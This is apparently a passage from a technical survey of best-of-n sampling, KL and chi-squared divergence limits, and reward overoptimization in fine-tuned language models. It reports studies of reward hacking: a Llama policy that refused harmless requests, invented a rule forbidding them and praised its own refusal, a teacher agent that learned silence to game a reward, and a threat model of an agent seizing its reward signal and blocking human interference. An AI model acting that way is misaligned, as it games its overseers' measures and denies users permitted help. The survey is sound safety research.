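Softening the choice also strengthens the guarantee against rare bad outputs, because it limits the probability of choosing any one answer in the pool, whatever its score. The multiplier in the guarantee falls from n to at most the fraction inside the logarithm of Aminian and colleagues' divergence bound. With 64 answers, rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.5$, the multiplier is at most 6.7 instead of 64.

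Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that the best amount of softening depends on the prompt. Their method uses the highest scores in each pool to set the weights. If only a few answers score near the maximum, it weights answers almost exponentially by reward, as soft best-of-n does. If many do, it relies less on high scores and moves towards weights that grow only linearly. With a typical steepness setting ($\lambda=0.1$), an answer with reward 1 gets 148 times the weight of one with reward 0.5 under exponential weights, but only 1.8 times under linear ones.

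Hsu and colleagues drew up to 1,024 answers per prompt from three open models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and from a fourth on general instructions. Plain and soft best-of-n typically overoptimized as n grew, so their answers eventually got worse, even within a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the original model. A purely linear method avoided this decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also avoided it and reached higher accuracy than the linear method. But its estimate of the top scores is noisy with fewer than about 50 answers, which makes it unsuitable for many practical uses of best-of-n, and its settings still need validation.

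*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* improves the scorer instead. SLOP (sharpened logarithmic opinion pool) takes a weighted sum of several models' scores, with the weights fitted on a small set of examples with known answers. In the main test, four small language models scored one another's answers to GSM8K problems by the probability they assigned to each answer. The table gives accuracy, averaged over pools of 20 to 200 answers. The best-of-n column uses whichever scorer did best.

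| Model that drew the answers | One draw | Best-of-n | SLOP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

SLOP's lead over the best single method is at most about three points, and it disappears for the strongest model. Much of the improvement for the weaker models seems to come from Phi, which got the largest weight in every pool. None of them was as accurate as a single sample from Phi.

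A second test, more relevant to bad scorers, paired a model that answers science questions about images with an artificial scorer that was wrong at a chosen rate. As the scorer got worse, calibration reduced its weight, and accuracy fell back towards the model's own level of about 63% to 66%. When the scorer did worse than random guessing, calibration gave it a negative weight, which made its errors useful. Both tests used 200 calibration examples from the same benchmark as the test questions, so they don't show how well the weights would work if the scorer failed in a new way.

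### What a developer would have to measure

To rely on the n-times bound, a developer needs an upper limit on $\varepsilon$. That requires a definition of a bad output and a way to recognize one without relying on the scorer. The developer must test the reference policy with the same temperature, instructions and tools as in deployment, on prompts that resemble real ones, including those from users trying to cause harm. A policy that almost never gives dangerous answers to ordinary questions may give them often when someone words a request cleverly.

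If $k$ draws contain no bad outputs, $\varepsilon$ is below about $3/k$ with 95% confidence, by the rule of thumb used earlier. To be equally confident that the rate of bad outputs per reply is below $\delta$, the developer needs about $3n/\delta$ draws without a bad output. For best-of-64 and a target of one in 10,000 replies, that is 1.92 million draws. If the checking process misses half of all bad outputs, the number doubles. For an agent, each draw has to be a complete run, unless the developer can set a limit on bad actions in every situation the agent might reach.

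The developer could instead test the finished system by checking 30,000 best-of-64 replies. This also takes 1.92 million draws, but only the 30,000 selected replies need checking. The result holds only for the scorer used in the test, so the developer would have to repeat the test after any change to the scorer. A limit measured on the reference policy holds for any scorer.

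## Whether a limit on divergence makes a fine-tuned model safe

RL fine-tuning does not cap the density ratio as best-of-n sampling does, but developers can limit its KL divergence with a penalty or by stopping the run at a chosen distance. Best-of-64 moves the policy by 3.17 nats, but a KL limit of 3.17 nats is thousands of times weaker against rare bad outputs than best-of-64's cap on the density ratio.

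### What a KL limit permits

Let $p$ be the reference policy's probability of giving a bad output, and $q$ the new policy's. Sorting all answers into bad ones and the rest cannot increase the divergence between two policies. A policy within $K$ nats of the reference must therefore satisfy

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le K$$

The left side is the earlier formula for the minimum divergence of a policy that is right with a given probability, applied here to bad answers. A policy can reach this limit exactly by multiplying the probability of every bad answer by $q/p$ and that of every other answer by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. The slightly looser bound $q\le(K+\log 2)/\log(1/p)$ is easier to use.

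The table assumes that the reference policy gives a bad output once in a million draws. For each KL limit, it compares the worst policy the limit allows with the worst that best-of-n could do at the same divergence.

| KL limit (nats) | Worst case for any policy | Worst case for best-of-n | Answers drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 6.3% | 0.0004% | 4 |
| 3.17 | 27% | 0.0064% | 64 |
| 5.91 | 48% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
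| 10.0 | 76% | 5.8% | 60,000 |
| 13.8 | 100% | 93% | 2.7 million |

The KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so limiting it does not cap individual density ratios, and some can be enormous even when the divergence is small. In the worst case at 3.17 nats, 27% of the answers have a density ratio of about 270,000, with a logarithm of 12.5. The other 73% have a logarithm of about −0.3, which brings the average down to 3.17. Capping the density ratio at 64 rules this out and also keeps the KL divergence below log 64, or 4.16 nats. Limiting only the average KL divergence over prompts is weaker than limiting it for each prompt, since a few prompts can account for most of the divergence.

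Making the bad output rarer in the reference model helps little, because the probability that a KL limit allows depends only on the logarithm of $p$. If the reference model produces the output once in a billion draws, a policy within 3.17 nats of it can still produce that output 18% of the time. A KL limit would have to be about 0.0002 nats to match best-of-64's guarantee for a one-in-a-million output. With normally distributed rewards, no policy that close to the reference could raise the average reward by more than 0.02 standard deviations, compared with 2.34 for best-of-64.

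These are worst cases, and a policy moves towards them only if its reward favours the bad output. But the error in the reward need not be large. Suppose the penalty is $\beta=0.1$, every other answer has the same reward, and the reward model scores the bad answer 1.28 points higher. On the usual scale, a lead of that size predicts people would prefer the bad answer 78% of the time. The tilted distribution produces the bad answer 27% of the time.

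### When the reference policy is an imitation

The bound depends on how often the reference policy gives a bad output, which can differ from how often the people it imitates would give one. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this difference can make a KL limit unreliable for a capable agent.

Suppose a trusted operator never deletes a certain file, and a model that imitates the operator deletes it one time in a thousand. By the measure that imitation training minimizes, the two are 0.001 nats apart. By the measure that limits RL fine-tuning, a policy identical to the imitator is zero nats from the imitator but infinitely far from the operator, because it sometimes deletes the file and the operator never does.

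Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and the imitator updates the weights as it sees more behaviour. The argument runs as follows:

1. Choose an event that has never happened and that a short program can recognize.
2. For each program that might explain the demonstrator, write a variant that behaves identically until the event and then pursues nearly the maximum reward.
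3. The variant needs only some extra instructions, which recognize the event, compute the reward and search for a good policy. If they take $\Delta$ bits, the variant's starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
4. Up to now, the variant has predicted the demonstrator exactly as well as the original, because the event has never happened. No amount of past data can lower its relative weight.
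5. When the event happens, the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its total weight. A policy that always behaves this way has a density ratio of at most $2^{\Delta}$, so its divergence is at most $\Delta\log 2$ nats.

The argument holds even if the demonstrator would never behave this way. It also holds however long the agent goes on acting, because the switch adds to the divergence only once. If the extra instructions took 1,000 bits, the switch would add at most 693 nats. A limit of 0.01 nats per action would add up to that much after 69,300 actions. The theorem doesn't establish that a total limit of 10 or 20 nats would fail, since the switch could well add more than that.

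More training data helps very little. It helps only by raising the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The danger also depends on the assumption that policies with nearly the maximum reward are unsafe. One example is an agent that secures its reward permanently by taking control of the reward signal and preventing people from interfering.

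### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real language model behaves at all like the ideal imitator by fine-tuning an agent based on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. A separate model rated how positive each student reply sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward.

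They first tried an ordinary KL penalty but could not tune it. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when they made the penalty strong enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. They instead built a network whose total divergence over each 256-token conversation could not exceed a fixed limit of either 10 or 20 nats.

With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, so mutual silence gave a steady reward. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used much of its allowed divergence on the first few empty turns, after which the original model assigned high probability to further silence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent could not change the spacing or make silence certain, but it used almost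 all of its allowed divergence moving toward the same behavior.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. It rated the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent 82% of the time. Worse teaching is unsurprising, because the reward measured only the student's mood. The more important result is that the change required so little divergence.

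In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, silent turns were about as frequent as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to a student's remarks, such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent moved further from human behaviour than from the model that imitates it. They did not check this guess against the training data.

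The evidence comes from only seven agents, three trained with 20 nats and four with 10, and the paper discards one of the four because it learned to earn much less reward than the others. The paper also acknowledges that silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment does not test the theorem's claim that reward-seeking policies are simple. It supports the narrower claim that RL can, with little divergence, amplify simple behaviour that an imitator has not ruled out.

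### Total variation and a more cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL to some other measures, such as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outputs. A total variation limit of 0.05 would let a policy produce an output 5% of the time even if the reference never produces it, whereas any finite KL limit would rule that output out. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximize expected reward become more likely, even when the reference imitates the trusted policy perfectly.

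Language models give almost every output some probability, so Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference policy. Their cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any explanation of the demonstrator that still has enough weight. Suppose one explanation gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5. The cautious imitator gives A 0.5 and B 0.4, and it asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the time.

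If the true explanation is among those considered, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A policy within 10 nats of this imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. The cautious imitator gives no probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, while an ordinary imitator may give them some. Requests for help also become rarer over time.

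Nobody has built such an imitator for language models. Cohen and colleagues say that a practical approximation may need new ideas, and they hesitate to recommend a simple ensemble of models where a catastrophe is possible. They also acknowledge that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a very capable system achieves, and that their negative result concerns an idealized learner that no computer could run.

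### Rewards with heavy tails

Even with a perfect reference policy, a small KL divergence can allow a very large increase in the proxy reward if the reward's distribution is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that for any such reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

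Suppose the reference policy's proxy reward exceeds any $t$ above 1 with probability $1/t^3$, so that its average is 1.5. If a new policy gives answers with rewards above 1,000 in 1% of cases, instead of the reference's one in a billion, its average reward rises by about 15, while its divergence from the reference is only 0.15 nats. A policy that gives answers with rewards above a million once in 100,000 cases, instead of once in $10^{18}$, gains about the same amount with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Best-of-64 sampling has a much larger divergence, 3.17 nats, but raises the average by only 3.9 because its samples would almost never include one of these answers.

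If the gold reward is not heavy-tailed, such small divergences barely change its average, even as the proxy reward rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The policy is no better on average than the reference but need not be worse, so the term overstates the result. The policy also behaves like the reference almost all the time, so an ordinary sample of its answers would show little difference.

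The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. RL cannot learn directly from an answer the model never samples, and a reward of a million would stand out in the training logs. When developers use a fixed penalty on divergence, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence keep growing. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value, as Ziegler and colleagues did, because the policy can then keep raising the proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme.

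For light-tailed rewards, the gold reward of the tilted distribution grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the reward model's error is independent of the gold reward and the gold reward has no upper limit. Without independence, this can fail even if the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of gold reward. In one of the paper's examples, the gold reward is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers with a gold reward between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. The highest proxy scores go to mediocre answers with large errors, so selecting ever higher scores brings the average gold reward back to zero.

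Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 points of reward.

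These reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, although a stronger search might find more extreme scores. Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization with similar reward models, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that it was caused by dependence between the error and the gold reward rather than by heavy tails. Heavy tails may matter more for agents rewarded for real outcomes such as trading profits. Capping the reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but it would also give a trading agent the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

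Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, artificially raised the size of each score from a small reward model to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. This made the extreme scores far larger but kept the order of the answers. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against the altered scores. With a KL penalty, the gold reward, which was the score from a stronger reward model, rose at first and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the starting model.

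### A KL penalty against language-model judges

A KL penalty also did not prevent overoptimization in an experiment with ordinary scores by Liu, Yu and colleagues (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026). They trained smaller models to imitate the scores of gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model that served as their gold judge. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, and others gave a score from 0 to 9 immediately.

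Every policy trained against a judge that did not reason ended up with high scores from that judge and low ones from the gold judge. Larger judges delayed the decline in gold scores but did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B against the largest of these judges, a 14-billion-parameter model, with KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five resulting policies exploited the judge similarly. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence.

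The test covered only one judge and one starting model. Liu and colleagues give the penalty weights but not the divergences the policies reached, so a strict limit of, say, 3 nats might still work. The result does show that adding a penalty with a weight in the tested range does not guarantee that a run is safe.

Their other runs, which had no KL penalty, show that gold scores can mislead. Policies trained against the reasoning judges also scored highly with the gold judge. The Llama policy did this by refusing harmless requests, inventing a rule that forbade them, and then praising its own refusal. On a separate creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A developer could not have relied on either judge to choose a safe divergence.

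### The case for staying close

Limiting the divergence still has benefits. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models that move less while learning a new task forget less of what they could do before. A limit can also keep answers in the range where the reward model is accurate.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make this second benefit precise. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the real goal in ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys when people drive normally. An RL agent that controlled some of the cars raised the average speed by blocking the motorway's entrance ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway flowing but left the cars on the ramps unable to move. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation in ordinary traffic did not reveal the problem.

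Their guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence, which is the average density ratio over the new policy's answers, minus one:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1$$

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the proxy and gold rewards over the reference policy's answers, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

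$$\text{gold gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

For best-of-n, the chi-squared divergence is at most $n^2/(2n-1)-1$. The table shows how strong the correlation must be for the theorem to guarantee any improvement, assuming the proxy reward is normally distributed.

| Policy | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 0.42 |
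| Best-of-64 | 3.17 | 31 | 0.91 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 0.99 |
| Tilted distribution | 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | Almost exactly 1 |

This is a good argument for small divergences. A moderately accurate reward model is enough to guarantee that best-of-4 helps, but at 20 nats no realistic correlation guarantees an improvement. The policy need not get worse without that guarantee. In Gao and colleagues' model of independent noise, for example, the gold reward never declines. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, points out that a policy should stay closer to the reference when the correlation is weaker.

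Laidlaw and colleagues also tested penalties in RLHF, using a larger reward model as the gold reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and a run without a penalty fell to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference within the variation across training runs, but both prevented the collapse. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result, because the penalized runs were compared with an unpenalized run that had already collapsed, not with its best checkpoint. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the gold reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which a developer can do only with a trustworthy gold measure.

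For agents that act over many steps, small changes to each action can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward favoured saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in individual actions did not improve on the reference policy, even with the best penalty strength. Penalizing changes in both the agent's actions and the situations it reached reduced the loss by about a third. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

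### Chi-squared penalties

Chi-squared divergence averages the density ratio instead of its logarithm, so a few enormous ratios make it very large. The policy that gives a one-in-a-million output 27% of the time has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats from the reference, but its chi-squared divergence is about 74,000. Best-of-64 has the same KL divergence and a chi-squared divergence of 31.

Under a chi-squared limit $C$, an event with reference probability $p$ can rise to a probability of at most $p+\sqrt{C\,p(1-p)}$. The table compares three limits, each set to exactly the divergence of best-of-64 sampling, again for a bad output with a reference probability of one in a million.

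| Limit | Highest possible rate of the bad output |
|---|---|
| KL of 3.17 nats | 27% |
| Chi-squared of 31 | 0.56% |
| Density ratio of 64 | 0.0064% |

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain why limiting chi-squared divergence helps when the reward model is imperfect. A reward model learns from the reference policy's answers, so its errors on those answers may be small on average, but a new policy can concentrate on the answers where the errors are large. By a standard inequality, the average size of the error under the new policy is at most the root-mean-square error under the reference times $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 points under the reference, the average error is at most 0.57 points under best-of-64 and at most 27 points under the policy with a chi-squared of 74,000.

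One proposed penalty adds chi-squared divergence to KL divergence. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the best policy under this penalty never makes an answer more than $1+R/\beta$ times as likely as before. Under a KL penalty alone, that limit is $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the two limits are 11 and about 22,000. The combined penalty therefore gives RL a cap like that of best-of-n, as long as training finds the best policy. The two penalties are not equally strict in other respects at the same $\beta$, so a fair comparison would adjust each until the policies earned the same reward.

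Huang and colleagues' method changes one line of DPO. DPO compares the logarithms of the density ratios of a preferred and a rejected answer, and their method adds the density ratio to each logarithm. They prove that the amount of preference data the method needs depends on how well the data cover the policy it is compared against. Ordinary DPO can need data that cover every policy the model could learn. The proof assumes that the model can represent the best policy under the divergence penalty.

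Stricter penalties also limit the damage from heavy tails. The gain in average reward is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the reward's standard deviation under the reference model. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the policy that gained 15 points while moving 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. A chi-squared limit of 31 would have capped the gain at 4.8 points.

Zhang and colleagues tested a family of such penalties, the Rényi divergences. Order 1 is KL, order 2 is the logarithm of one plus chi-squared, and higher orders approach the logarithm of the largest density ratio. With orders from 2 to 10, the gold reward in their heavy-tailed experiment usually rose and then levelled off instead of collapsing. Higher orders also differed from KL in this way when the policy learned to exploit flaws in a reward model directly. However, they used the same penalty weight for every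 order, and a higher order never gives a smaller divergence, so some of the advantage may come from the penalty's strength rather than its form.

Chi-squared is also much harder to measure than KL. A few thousand answers are enough to estimate a KL divergence of 10 nats. If the log-ratios are normally distributed, the average density ratio at that divergence is about 485 million, and half of that average comes from answers that together turn up about once in 260,000 draws. An ordinary test would miss these answers and greatly underestimate chi-squared. A developer who trains with a chi-squared penalty therefore can't easily confirm that the finished model is within the intended limit, whereas the cap for best-of-n follows directly from the number of draws.
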